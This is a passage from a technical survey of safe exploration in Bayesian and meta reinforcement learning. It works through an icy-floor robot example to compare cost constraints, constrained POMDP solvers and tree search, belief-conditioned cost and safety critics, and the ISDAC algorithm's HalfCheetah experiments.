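$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{z\sim p}\big[V_r^z(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{z\sim p}\big[V_c^z(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

Both expectations average over the prior and chance outcomes. A planner can therefore assign each action its cost averaged over the current belief, $\bar c(x,b,a)=\sum_z b(z)\,c_z(x,a)$, and the expected sum of these averaged costs equals the left-hand side of the constraint. On the floor, the averaged cost of a fast step is $0.5b$. *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Poupart, 2012) limits exploration in this way, by bounding the expected total cost that an agent incurs while it learns.

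With $d=1$, the constraint allows the robot to go fast at every step. This policy earns more than any other, and its average cost is exactly 1, although the robot slips five times on ice. The constraint even allows the robot to probe, learn that the floor is icy and go fast anyway. The robot would then slip a total of $0.1+9\times 0.5=4.6$ times on ice, or 0.92 times on average across tasks, which is within the limit. An optimizer would not choose this second policy, since going fast from the start earns more.

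A smaller budget reduces the number of slips but doesn't remove the problem. With $d=0.5$, the robot can go fast until its first slip at an average cost of 0.2, which leaves 0.3 of the budget. Each further fast step on ice adds 0.5 slips, or 0.1 averaged over tasks, and also adds reward. The best policy therefore uses the rest of the budget for three more fast steps in expectation, even though the robot now knows the floor is icy. For instance, it can go fast with probability 0.375 at every step after the first slip. On ice, the robot then slips 2.5 times in expectation.

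The rarer a task is under the prior, the higher its cost can be while the average stays within the limit. If costs are never negative, a limit of $d$ on the average guarantees only that $V_c^z(\pi)\le d/p(z)$ in task $z$. For ice this bound is $1/0.2=5$, which the always-fast policy reaches. If only one floor in a thousand were icy, the bound would be 1,000 slips, which gives no protection in a walk of ten steps. In a continuous family each task has probability zero, so the average gives no guarantee for any particular one.

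### Limits on each task, each episode and each walk

A designer can instead require $V_c^z(\pi)\le d$ for every task $z$ that the prior allows. Ni and Kamgarpour cite some methods for constrained meta-reinforcement learning that satisfy the constraint in expectation over tasks and others that satisfy it in every task. Conditional value at risk, an average over the worst fraction of cases, lies between the two. A per-task limit of 1 rules out both the always-fast robot and the one that ignores its own probe. It allows the robot to go fast until its first slip, which has an expected cost of 0.999 on ice. Because a limit of one expected slip allows at most two fast steps on average on ice, no policy within the limit can earn more than $0.8\times 10+0.2\times 5.2=9.04$, and going fast until the first slip earns that to two decimal places.

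A policy is jointly safe if it meets the constraint in every task of the family, and a per-task limit makes sense only if such a policy exists. Ni and Kamgarpour make the slightly stronger assumption that one policy meets every task's constraint by the same positive margin. In autonomous driving, such a policy would avoid all collisions in every task. To find one, they point to a method by Xu and Zhu that repeatedly improves the policy on the task whose constraint it currently violates most. On the floor, going slowly throughout is jointly safe for any budget. But if slow steps also slipped on ice with probability 0.1, every action there would carry at least that risk. The expected number of slips in ten steps on ice would then be at least one, so no policy could meet a per-task limit of 0.5. A limit of 0.5 on the average over tasks would still be easy to meet.

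If the agent stays in the same task for several episodes, the limit can apply to each of them. With $C_k$ for the total cost of episode $k$, the condition is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[C_k\mid z]\le d\quad\text{for every episode }k\text{ and every task }z.$$

A cost limit can apply to the average over episodes or to each episode separately. For example, a robot might walk fast throughout its first episode and, if it slipped at all, walk slowly in every later one. On ice, it slips five times in the first episode and almost never afterwards. Over ten episodes it averages about 0.5 slips per episode, which meets an average limit of 1, but the first episode breaks a per-episode limit of 1. A robot that slows down after its first slip meets both limits. Ni and Kamgarpour's definition of safe exploration is similar to the per-episode limit, since it requires every policy that the algorithm runs to be feasible.

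Theoretical work often accepts a weaker standard. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) studies posterior sampling without episodic resets. It proves that the total amount by which costs exceed the limit, averaged over the prior, grows roughly with the square root of time. The average overrun per step therefore shrinks, but much of the total may come early. If no policy meets the limit in a sampled task, the algorithm chooses actions uniformly at random until it next samples a task. On ice, choosing randomly among fast, slow and probe would cause 0.2 slips per step.

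For harm that nobody can undo, the number of violations matters less than whether there is one. The corresponding constraint is

$$P_\pi\big(\text{the agent never enters an unsafe state}\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

If a slip counts as entering an unsafe state, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Cost averaged over the prior | Cost on ice | Chance of any slip on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
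| Probe, then fast if dry and slow if icy | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast until the first slip, then slow | 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Probe, then fast whatever the result | 0.92 | 4.6 | 0.998 |
| Always fast | 1 | 5 | 0.999 |

The last column does not distinguish the robot that stops after one slip from the robot that never stops, although the second falls five times as often. This is appropriate if the first fall destroys the robot, but misleading if the fall only dents it. Averaged over the prior, the always-fast robot's chance of slipping at least once is just under 0.2, so it satisfies the constraint with $\delta=0.2$. But if the constraint must hold on ice with $\delta=0.1$, only the first two policies in the table satisfy it.

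A limit on expected cost can enforce a limit on this probability, because the chance of at least one slip is never larger than the expected number of slips. An expected cost of at most 0.1 therefore keeps the chance at or below 0.1, but a chance of at most 0.1 does not guarantee an expected cost that low. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) shows how to write the probability of being in an unsafe state at one step as an expected cost under the belief. Adding these costs over a walk gives the expected number of unsafe steps, not the probability of ever being unsafe. For the always-fast robot on ice, the sum is 5, which is too large to be a probability.

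### One limit at the start, or a limit at every belief

The designer must also decide when the limit applies. In the constrained Bayes-adaptive MDP, it applies only to the expected cost under the prior, so the agent doesn't have to meet it again after learning that the task is more dangerous than expected. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) illustrate the consequence in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* with a rover that must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A gives more reward than tunnel B but has a 0.5 probability of being rocky, and rocks cause wheel damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The cost limit is 5. The rover gets a reading of tunnel A that is correct with probability 0.8. After a bad reading, the expected cost of tunnel A is 8, which is over the limit, and after a good one it is 2.

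Since the two readings are equally likely, a rover that enters tunnel A regardless of the reading has an expected cost of 5 and meets the limit. In Ho and colleagues' simplified version of the problem, this policy is optimal, even though half the time it sends the rover into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8 when a safe one is available. They call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Another example is the robot with a budget of 0.5 that keeps going fast on known ice.

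Replanning after each observation doesn't fix this, because the new plan may remove the reason for the first action. After a bad reading, a rover that replans with a budget of 5 takes tunnel B. Ho and colleagues show that, given this later choice, a different first move would have earned more.

Their remedy is to impose the limit again at every belief the agent can reach. With $h_t$ for the context after $t$ steps and $W(h_t)$ for the expected cost charged so far along it, the condition is

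$$W(h_t)+\gamma^t V_c^\pi(b_t)\le d\quad\text{for every reachable }h_t,$$

where $V_c^\pi(b_t)$ is the expected future cost from belief $b_t$. Equivalently, the agent carries a remaining budget $m$, which starts at $d$ and changes by

$$m_{t+1}=\frac{m_t-\bar c(x_t,b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

and its expected future cost must never exceed $m$. On the floor $\gamma=1$, so the rule simply subtracts the charge. With $d=1$, a robot that goes fast and slips at once has a belief of 1 in ice and a remaining budget of $1-0.1=0.9$. Nine more fast steps would cost 4.5, so the rule excludes the always-fast policy. It also excludes the robot that ignores its own probe, which would have 0.98 left and face the same 4.5.

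A limit at every belief is still weaker than a limit on every task. With $d=0.25$, a robot that goes fast until its first slip always satisfies the recursive condition, because its charges so far plus its expected future cost never rise above about 0.22. Its cost on ice is still 0.999. The robot takes its risks while its belief gives ice a low probability, and the rule charges for them at that probability. Ho and colleagues describe the recursive limit as lying between a limit on the average and a worst-case limit.

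The rule subtracts expected cost from the budget, so a robot that falls on its first step loses only 0.1 of its budget. The remaining 0.9 allows one more deliberate fast step on ice. Subtracting the actual cost would leave no budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses the actual cost. Its algorithm starts with a known safe policy. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking one more action and then following the safe policy. If the total would reach $d$, the agent switches to the safe policy and stays with it. On the floor, with $d=1$ and slow steps as the safe policy, the total for a fast step is at most 0.5 before any slip, which is allowed, and 1.5 after a slip, which is not. This check therefore produces the policy of running until the first slip, without planning over beliefs.

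Tracking the budget also clarifies what separates the two kinds of limit. A planner can treat $(x,b,m)$ as the state, so that a cautious past and a reckless past lead to different decisions even at the same belief. If the limit applies only at the start, the planner may give each possible outcome $o$ its own remaining budget $m_o$, provided that

$$\bar c(x,b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid x,b,a)\,m_o\le m.$$

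In the cave, it gives a budget of 8 to the bad reading and 2 to the good one. The recursive limit gives every outcome the same remaining budget, so a good reading can no longer offset recklessness after a bad one.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose the limit on expected cost, averaged over the prior, is 0.01. A probe has an expected cost of 0.02 and a first fast step has an expected cost of 0.1. Slow steps leave the belief unchanged, so the only deterministic policy within the limit is to go slowly throughout, which has a return of 4. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin at the start, probing on heads and going slowly on tails, its expected cost is $0.5\times 0.02=0.01$ and its expected return is $0.5\times 7.92+0.5\times 4=5.96$. As on visible ice, randomizing lets the robot use budget that a deterministic policy would leave unused.

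The recursive limit rules this out because it still applies after the coin flip. A robot whose coin has come up heads is about to incur a cost of 0.02, and the cost it would have incurred on tails no longer counts. Ho and colleagues prove that when the limit applies at every belief, some optimal policy is deterministic, provided that any policy meets the limit. In the floor example, applying the limit at every belief lowers the reward by 1.96.

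Whether that is a loss depends on the application. Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, note that doctors are generally not allowed to choose treatments at random for identical patients. They tested forbidding randomness on six problems. With a fixed number of steps, the restriction usually made little difference to the reward but increased computing time considerably. With an unlimited number of steps, it tended to lower the reward and hardly affected computing time.

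### The exact solution as a linear programme

Exact methods treat the constrained Bayes-adaptive MDP as a special kind of constrained partially observable MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the state and receives only observations that depend on it. A hidden task fits this model if the state is the pair of physical state and task, where the task never changes and the agent sees only the physical state. *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2017) uses this formulation for problems where the transition probabilities are unknown and the rewards and costs are known. (For the floor to fit the paper's model, a slip would have to be a state with a cost of 1.) The paper then converts the POMDP into a constrained MDP over information states.

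A constrained MDP has an exact solution by linear programming, the maximization of a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are occupancies $y(s,b,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in physical state $s$ with belief $b$. The programme is

$$\max_{y\ge 0}\sum_{s,b,a}R(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,b,a}C(s,a)\,y(s,b,a)\le d$$

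and, for every information state $(s',b')$,

$$\sum_{a'}y(s',b',a')=\mathbf 1\big[(s',b')=(s_0,b_0)\big]+\gamma\sum_{s,b,a}T(s',b'\mid s,b,a)\,y(s,b,a).$$

Under the last condition, the agent acts in an information state as often as it starts or arrives there. The policy is random because it chooses each action with probability proportional to its occupancy. For a budget of 0.01 on the floor, the solution gives the probe and the slow step an occupancy of 0.5 each at the first step.

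The floor example requires only a small programme, because the robot can hold just twelve beliefs when it chooses an action: certainty either way, and one for each number of clean fast steps from zero to nine. When the transition probabilities can take any value, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the programme has infinitely many variables and constraints. Solving even an unconstrained POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known.

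*Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) keeps a finite set of beliefs and treats every other belief as a weighted mixture of them. Lee and colleagues explain that this fails in their setting because their beliefs are Dirichlet distributions, the smooth densities that correspond to transition counts, and there is no straightforward way to write one as a mixture of a few others. Instead, after each observation, their model computes the exact new belief and then moves at random to one of the stored beliefs within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, with nearer ones more likely.

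They prove that the resulting error in the optimal reward is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,(\tau-\tau\gamma+C_{\max})\,R_{\max}}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}\,\epsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest reward and cost of one step, and $\tau$ is the amount by which the designer could cut the budget and still leave a policy that meets it. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the other constants equal to 1, it is about a million times $\epsilon$, whereas no policy can earn more than 100 in total. It is therefore informative only if the stored beliefs lie within 0.0001 of every belief the model produces. It also concerns reward alone and does not limit how far the real cost may exceed the budget.

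In experiments the method did much better than the bound suggests. The test problems were a five-state chain, a 264-state maze, a walk near a cliff and a cart that balances a pole, and the baseline was CBEETLE, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues. On the cliff with one unknown probability and a budget of 30, CBEETLE took 207 minutes, exceeded the budget with a cost of 54.6 and got a reward of −104.5. The new method took 1.5 minutes, with a cost of 26.0 and a reward of 150.2. CBEETLE did better in the chain when the budget was loose, with a reward of 356 against 340 at a budget of 100. The new method was more cautious when there were more unknowns. With two unknown probabilities in the chain instead of one, its reward at that budget fell from 340 to 327 and its cost from 91 to 84.

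In the cart-pole results, the approximation led the model to overestimate costs. For budgets of 50, 40 and 30, it predicted costs of 49.5, 40 and 30, but the real costs were 30.2, 16.0 and 7.0. The agent stayed within each budget but gave up reward unnecessarily. An underestimate would have broken the limit, and Helmeczi and colleagues did find overruns in some of their problems with a related approximation.

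### Tree search with a price on cost

Planning for every belief in advance wastes computation if the agent will meet only a few of them. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents CC-POMCP, an algorithm that plans from the current belief instead and needs only a simulator. Each simulation draws a hidden state from the belief, plays out a sequence of actions and observations, and adds the result to a tree of possible histories. For each history $h$, the tree stores the average future reward $Q_R(h,a)$ and cost $Q_C(h,a)$ of every action $a$.

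An obvious way to respect the budget is to discard any action whose estimated cost exceeds it. Lee and colleagues used this as their baseline, and it behaved almost at random, since early estimates are poor and nearly every action looks too expensive. CC-POMCP puts a price $\lambda$ on cost, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and chooses the action that maximizes

$$Q_R(h,a)-\lambda\,Q_C(h,a)+\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

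where $N$ counts visits and the last term, with weight $\kappa$, favours actions the search has rarely tried. This exploration takes place inside the simulator and harms nobody. After every simulation the price moves by $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,(Q_C(h_0,a)-d)$, where $h_0$ is the current history and $\alpha$ a step size. It rises when the preferred action is too costly and falls when the budget is not fully used.

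The right penalty $\lambda$ minimizes $V_\lambda+\lambda d$, where $V_\lambda$ is the best attainable value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. On the floor with $d=0.01$, this is 196 per slip, the penalty at which probing and going slowly throughout are equally good. The search exceeds the cost limit when the penalty is lower and stays under it when the penalty is higher, so the penalty converges to 196. Both policies are then worth 4, and $4+196\times 0.01=5.96$ is the reward of the robot that tosses a coin. The penalty alone does not determine how to choose between tied actions, so CC-POMCP solves a small linear programme that mixes them until the expected cost matches the limit. With one cost limit, an optimal policy needs to randomize in at most one place.

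After the agent acts, the next search needs a new cost budget. Lee and colleagues set it by adapting admissible cost, which Piunovskiy and Mao introduced in 2000. With an exact search tree, the new budget is the future cost that the old plan assigned to the agent's new belief. In the cave, this would be 8 after a bad reading, and the rover would continue into the rocks as planned. But the pseudocode of CC-POMCP computes the budget from the action alone, which in effect averages over observations. This gives 5 in the cave, so the rover would abandon that plan. The two descriptions of the algorithm therefore lead to different behaviour in cases where the timing of the limit matters.

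The main test was Rocksample, a simulated Mars rover that has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones without knowing which are which. Examining a rock has a cost of 1, and the budget is 1, so gathering information uses up the budget. With 3,201 states, CC-POMCP came close to the linear programme of Poupart and colleagues, with a cost of 0.79. With 12,544 states, the linear programme failed to find a policy within the budget. CC-POMCP still stayed within it with 7.4 million states, with a cost of 0.69 compared with 16.27 for the baseline.

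In the video game Pong, which has no hidden task, the agent incurred a cost for moving its paddle away from the centre. It won while staying within cost limits of 100 and 50. With a limit of 20, it lost 20.1 to 2.2 and incurred a cost of 25.4, so the search did not guarantee that the agent would stay within a tight limit.

### Later planners

CC-POMCP uses the same Lagrange multiplier to penalize cost throughout the search tree, although the multiplier should be higher for a history that has used up the budget than for one that has used none of it. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) show in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* that a single multiplier can make the search miss the best plan when that plan takes a risk first and is careful afterwards. A high multiplier leads the search to overly cautious plans, and a low one leads it to reckless plans.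 Their method gives each history its own multiplier and updates it using the budget remaining at that history.

One test is a constrained version of the tiger problem, in which the agent must open one of two doors, a tiger waits behind one of them, and listening gives a noisy hint. The search usually opened a door at once with a single penalty but listened first with local penalties, and the share of runs that went over the budget of 0.9 fell from 59% to 27%. In a navigation problem, that share fell from 10% to 2%. In a carbon storage problem with a budget of zero, it rose from 80% to 90%, based on ten runs each.

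Which agent did better on the tiger problem depends on whether the limit applies to expected cost or to the cost of each run. The formal problem limits only expected cost, and both agents met that limit, with an average cost of 0.66 for the single-price agent and 0.30 for the agent with local prices. The single-price agent also earned a higher reward, −4.8 against −16.2. The agent with local prices was safer only in that fewer of its runs exceeded the budget.

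Other work has made the search scale better. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) extended it to continuous actions and observations by limiting how quickly the tree branches. *Threshold UCT* (2024) bases the search on Pareto curves, which show the trade-offs between reward and cost that no other plan improves on in both respects. It reports good results with fewer samples than earlier algorithms needed.

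None of this ensures that the plan is within budget if the search stops early. Helmeczi and colleagues compared six earlier solution methods and listed only two that guarantee a policy within the limit. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) obtains such a guarantee by searching over ready-made controllers instead of single actions. If every controller keeps its expected cost within the budget it receives, the whole plan meets the limit no matter when the search stops. Part of the safety problem therefore falls to the designer, who has to supply controllers that keep to their budgets under the agent's current belief.

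## Cost critics that take the belief as input

A planner that searches over future beliefs needs a simulator and has to search again before every action. A cost critic does most of that work in advance. It is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts the future cost of an action, so at meta-test the agent only has to evaluate it. In ordinary safe reinforcement learning, the critic's inputs are the physical state and the action. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) gives a common form:

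$$Q_c(x,a)=c(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{x'}\Big[\min_{a'}Q_c(x',a')\Big].$$

The value of an action is its immediate cost plus the lowest expected cost that the agent could achieve from the next state.

If the task is hidden, no function of $x$ and $a$ alone can predict the cost correctly. In the floor example, the robot is upright before every step, so a critic that takes only $x$ and $a$ as input must predict the same immediate cost for every fast step. If its training data come from robots that always go fast on floors drawn from the prior, it predicts 0.1 slips per fast step. The correct figure is 0.1 at the start, 0.015 after three fast steps without a slip, and 0.5 after a slip. If the designer forbids any step with a predicted cost above 0.05, the robot never goes fast, even when a probe has shown that the floor is dry. If the limit is 0.2, the robot may keep going fast on ice after slipping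 on it.

The prediction also depends on the behavior of the robots that collected the data. Robots that slow down after their first slip take ten fast steps on a dry floor but about two on ice, so only 2.4% of their fast steps end in a slip. A critic trained on their data would predict 0.024 slips for the first fast step on a new floor, but the real risk is four times as high.

### Expected cost on information states

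Adding the belief to the inputs removes this error. Let $Q_c^\pi(x,b,a)$ be the expected total cost if the agent takes action $a$ in physical state $x$ with belief $b$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The immediate part is $\bar c(x,b,a)$, the cost averaged over the belief. The rest depends on the outcome $o$, which has probability $P(o\mid x,b,a)$ and leads to a new physical state $x'$ and a new belief $b'$. The information state retains everything that matters for the future, so the remaining cost is the same function at the new point:

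$$Q_c^\pi(x,b,a)=\bar c(x,b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid x,b,a)\,V_c^\pi(x',b'),\qquad V_c^\pi(x,b)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x,b)\,Q_c^\pi(x,b,a).$$

Ho and colleagues define the same two quantities for constrained POMDPs in general.

Using the updated belief $b'$ has a large effect on the expected cost. Suppose the robot goes fast until its first slip and slowly afterwards. With $n$ steps left, its expected cost is $b(1-0.5^n)$, which is just under 0.2 for $b=0.2$ and $n=10$. The equation gives the same result. The first step costs 0.1, and with probability 0.9 the robot continues with a belief of 0.111 and nine steps to go, which adds about 0.1. If the belief stayed at 0.2 after every clean step, each further step would carry a 10% risk, and the total would be $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$. Clean steps are evidence that the floor is dry, so a critic that did not update the belief would overstate the cost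 of this policy more than threefold.

A critic can learn the equation's averages over the belief from the costs that actually occur in training. Each episode takes place in one task and produces only that task's costs, but the averaging happens across episodes. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) proves that if a task is drawn from the prior and the agent plays out a whole trajectory in it, the next state and reward, given the history so far, follow exactly the belief-averaged distribution. The argument extends to costs, since a cost is one more part of the observed outcome. The proof requires complete trajectories from sampled tasks, so it doesn't cover an arbitrary mixture of states and beliefs.

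### The probability of never failing

Expected cost counts violations, so it treats one chance in two of a single fall as equal to one chance in twenty of ten falls. Li and colleagues want the agent to satisfy its constraint at every state it visits, and they define a safety value that measures the chance of this. In task $z$, a state is safe if a constraint function $h_z(x)$ is at least zero. The agent observes the constraint value of its current state, so it always knows whether that state is safe, even if it doesn't know the task. Let $g(x,b)$ be 1 if the state is safe and 0 if not, and let $\tau$ be the time of the first violation, which is infinite if there is none. The safety value is

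$$Q_h^\pi(x,b,a)=P^\pi(\tau=\infty\mid x,b,a)=\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}g(x_t,b_t)\Big].$$

The product is 1 as long as every factor is 1, and a single violation makes it 0 for good.

The recursion follows by taking out the first factor, which the agent already knows, and averaging over the next outcome. What remains is the same problem from the next information state:

$$Q_h^\pi(x,b,a)=g(x,b)\sum_o P(o\mid x,b,a)\,V_h^\pi(x',b').$$

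For the safest possible policy, $V_h^*(x,b)=\max_a Q_h^*(x,b,a)$ replaces $V_h^\pi$. This policy never needs to randomize, because an average of several actions' values cannot exceed the highest of them. In constrained planning, the agent randomizes to use up its budget, but there is no budget here.

As a learning rule, the recursion has a defect. If some function satisfies it, so does half that function, and so does a function that is zero everywhere. The equation relates each value to later ones but nothing fixes their overall scale, so a network could satisfy it perfectly and rate every action as certain to fail. Li and colleagues therefore introduce a safety discount factor $\gamma_h$ below 1 and define

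$$Q_{h,\gamma_h}^\pi(x,b,a)=(1-\gamma_h)\,\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_h^t\prod_{k=0}^{t}g(x_k,b_k)\Big].$$

The new quantity is also a probability. Suppose the episode ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$, regardless of the task and the agent's actions, so that it ends at time $T=t$ with probability $(1-\gamma_h)\gamma_h^t$. The product up to time $t$ is 1 exactly when the agent is still safe at $t$, so the sum is the probability that the agent is still safe when the episode ends, $P(\tau>T)$. The average $T$ is 9 with $\gamma_h=0.9$ and 99 with $\gamma_h=0.99$.

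Separating the first term as before gives the discounted recursion, here for the safest policy:

$$Q_{h,\gamma_h}^*(x,b,a)=g(x,b)\Big[(1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h\sum_o P(o\mid x,b,a)\max_{a'}Q_{h,\gamma_h}^*(x',b',a')\Big].$$

The term $1-\gamma_h$ fixes the scale. The factor $\gamma_h$ on the later values makes the right-hand side a contraction, meaning that it brings any two candidate functions closer together. If two functions differ by at most $D$ at every information state and action, and the right-hand side is applied to both, the $1-\gamma_h$ terms cancel in the difference between the results. This leaves $\gamma_h g$ times an average of differences at the next information states. None of these exceeds $D$, because the maxima of two functions cannot differ by more than the functions do, so the new difference is at most $\gamma_h D$. Repeating the update therefore converges to the same function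 from any starting point. The guaranteed rate is slower for longer horizons. The bound on the error halves about every 7 updates with $\gamma_h=0.9$ and about every 69 with $\gamma_h=0.99$.

Li and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the original one as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1. The discounted value is arguably more useful when no policy is perfectly safe. If the agent has a 0.001 risk of failure at every step, it is certain to fail eventually, so the original value is zero, the same as for a risk of 0.5. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the discounted values for these two risks are about 0.91 and 0.02.

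The device comes from reachability analysis, the part of control theory that asks which states a system can avoid. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes an earlier equation by Fisac and colleagues, which combines a safety measure $\ell$ at the current state with the value at the next one:

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\max\{\ell(x),V(x')\}.$$

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also treats $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues, but for agents that must reach a target as well as avoid danger. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies safety indicators as Li and colleagues do, but for an agent that must safely reach a set of base states. Li and colleagues add the belief, so their recursion includes an update by Bayes' rule.

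Because of the factor $g$, every action taken from an unsafe state has a value of zero. A runner that has exceeded its speed limit gets the same score for braking as for accelerating. The safety value therefore can't show how to recover, and a trained network has to generalize from nearby safe states. An expected-cost critic would still rate braking as better, since it leads to fewer further violations.

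### Safety values on the floor

Suppose the robot takes one step and then goes slowly, which is the safest it can do. A fast step causes a slip with probability $0.5b$, and a probe causes one with probability $0.1b$, so their undiscounted safety values are $1-0.5b$ and $1-0.1b$.

| What has happened | Belief in ice | Fast | Probe | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
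| One clean fast step | 0.111 | 0.944 | 0.989 | 1 |
| Two clean fast steps | 0.059 | 0.971 | 0.994 | 1 |
| A slip, and the robot is up again | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

The robot is in the same physical state in every row. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the first fast step scores 0.901 instead of 0.90, so discounting makes little difference.

A simple way to use such values is to allow an action only if its value is at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the robot can probe at the start but cannot go fast until it finds that the floor is dry. With $\delta=0.01$, it cannot probe either, so the filter prevents it from ever learning whether the floor is dry.

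However, the threshold does not limit the total risk to $\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, the rule allows the first fast step, whose value is exactly 0.90. Each clean step raises the value of the next, so the robot can go fast until it slips. Its chance of slipping at some point in the walk is 0.2, twice $\delta$, and on ice it is 0.999. Each value holds only if the robot is as careful as possible afterwards, but the rule allows it to go fast again at the next step. To limit the total risk, the designer would have to evaluate the policy the robot actually follows, whose safety value at the start is 0.8, or carry a remaining risk budget from step to step.

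### How ISDAC works

Li and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm, Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC). Its encoder follows PEARL's probabilistic design and outputs a Gaussian over a latent vector $\xi$. The context includes constraint values as well as states, actions and rewards.

Two actor-critic pairs use the latent vector. The task actor $\pi$ is trained to maximize reward, with critic $Q_r$. The safety actor $\pi_h$ is trained only to avoid violations, and its critic $Q_h$ estimates the discounted safety value. The task actor is stochastic to encourage exploration, while the safety actor is deterministic. Each critic consists of two networks, and the algorithm uses the lower of their estimates. A sigmoid at the output keeps the safety estimate between 0 and 1.

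For a stored transition from $x$ to $x'$, where $g$ records whether $x$ was safe, the safety critic learns to match the target

$$y_h=g\Big[(1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h\,Q_h\big(x',\pi_h(x',\xi),\xi\big)\Big].$$

This is the discounted recursion with the sum replaced by one observed outcome and the maximum replaced by the safety actor's choice. The safety actor learns to choose the action with the highest $Q_h$.

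The task actor learns to raise its reward subject to $Q_h\ge 1-\delta$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns this into a single objective,

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[Q_r(x,a,\xi)+\lambda\,Q_h(x,a,\xi)\big],$$

plus a bonus for randomness. The multiplier rises while the average safety value is below $1-\delta$ and falls towards zero while it is above. Li and colleagues introduce $\delta$ as a small constant for numerical stability, not as a tolerance for risk. Some slack is necessary in any case, because a sigmoid approaches 1 without reaching it, and a threshold of exactly 1 would reject every action.

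The objective averages over many stored states and tasks, so training alone could let safe actions in some of them offset dangerous actions in others. A safety filter checks each action separately. Before every step, the agent draws $\xi$ from the encoder and an action from the task actor. If the safety critic scores that action below $1-\delta$, the agent takes the safety actor's action instead. The filter runs during both meta-training and meta-test.

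The encoder learns from the errors of both critics, so training pushes it to separate tasks that differ only in how dangerous they are. Its loss also includes PEARL's KL penalty.

### Two experiments with a running robot

The tests use HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is standard in this field. In the first test, the hidden task is whether to run forwards or backwards. The reward at each step is the robot's velocity in the right direction minus a small effort penalty, $0.05\|a\|^2$. The robot must keep its speed at or below 6.0. Since running faster earns more reward, reward and safety conflict in both tasks.

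In the second test, the robot must match a hidden target velocity $v^*$ between 0 and 3, and loses reward in proportion to $|v-v^*|$. The speed limit is 1.5, so about half of the possible targets are above it. A robot with a target of 1 can meet it safely, but one with a target of 3 should run at 1.5 and lose 1.5 reward per step. The 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks each have their own target.

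Li and colleagues compare ISDAC with PEARL, which ignores the constraint, and with PEARL-Lagrangian, their combination of PEARL and SAC-Lagrangian. SAC-Lagrangian is a widely used method that learns a cost critic and subtracts a multiple of predicted cost from the actor's objective. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* gives the objective that the actor maximizes as $Q_r-\lambda(Q_c-\delta_c)$, where $\delta_c$ is a cost threshold that the designer can tune and $\lambda$ adjusts to enforce it. The constraint therefore applies to expected cumulative cost. All three methods use the same hyperparameters, and each curve shows the mean and standard deviation of three training runs.

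PEARL achieved high returns but often exceeded the speed limit. PEARL-Lagrangian exceeded it less often, but its violations stayed well above zero. ISDAC kept violations near zero in both environments, with returns that Li and colleagues call competitive. It performed about as well as PEARL at low target velocities, but its returns were lower at high ones because it stayed within the limit.

The comparison supports ISDAC as a whole over PEARL-Lagrangian, a simple Lagrangian method. The two differ in ISDAC's safety target, second actor and filter, but Li and colleagues did not test these separately. A filter might remove most violations even with an ordinary cost critic. They also do not state PEARL-Lagrangian's cost threshold, and a threshold above zero would permit some violations. They left out three existing safe meta-reinforcement learning methods because they could not get these to perform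 satisfactorily within the interaction budget.

For safe exploration, the most important figure would be the number of violations while the robot is still inferring its task. Li and colleagues count unsafe steps per test episode. They describe meta-test as a period of gathering context followed by formal evaluation, but they do not say whether the counts include the context-gathering period.

### One sample in place of a belief

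Li and colleagues do not discuss how far ISDAC departs from their theory, so the gaps below are inferences from their equations, pseudocode and benchmarks.

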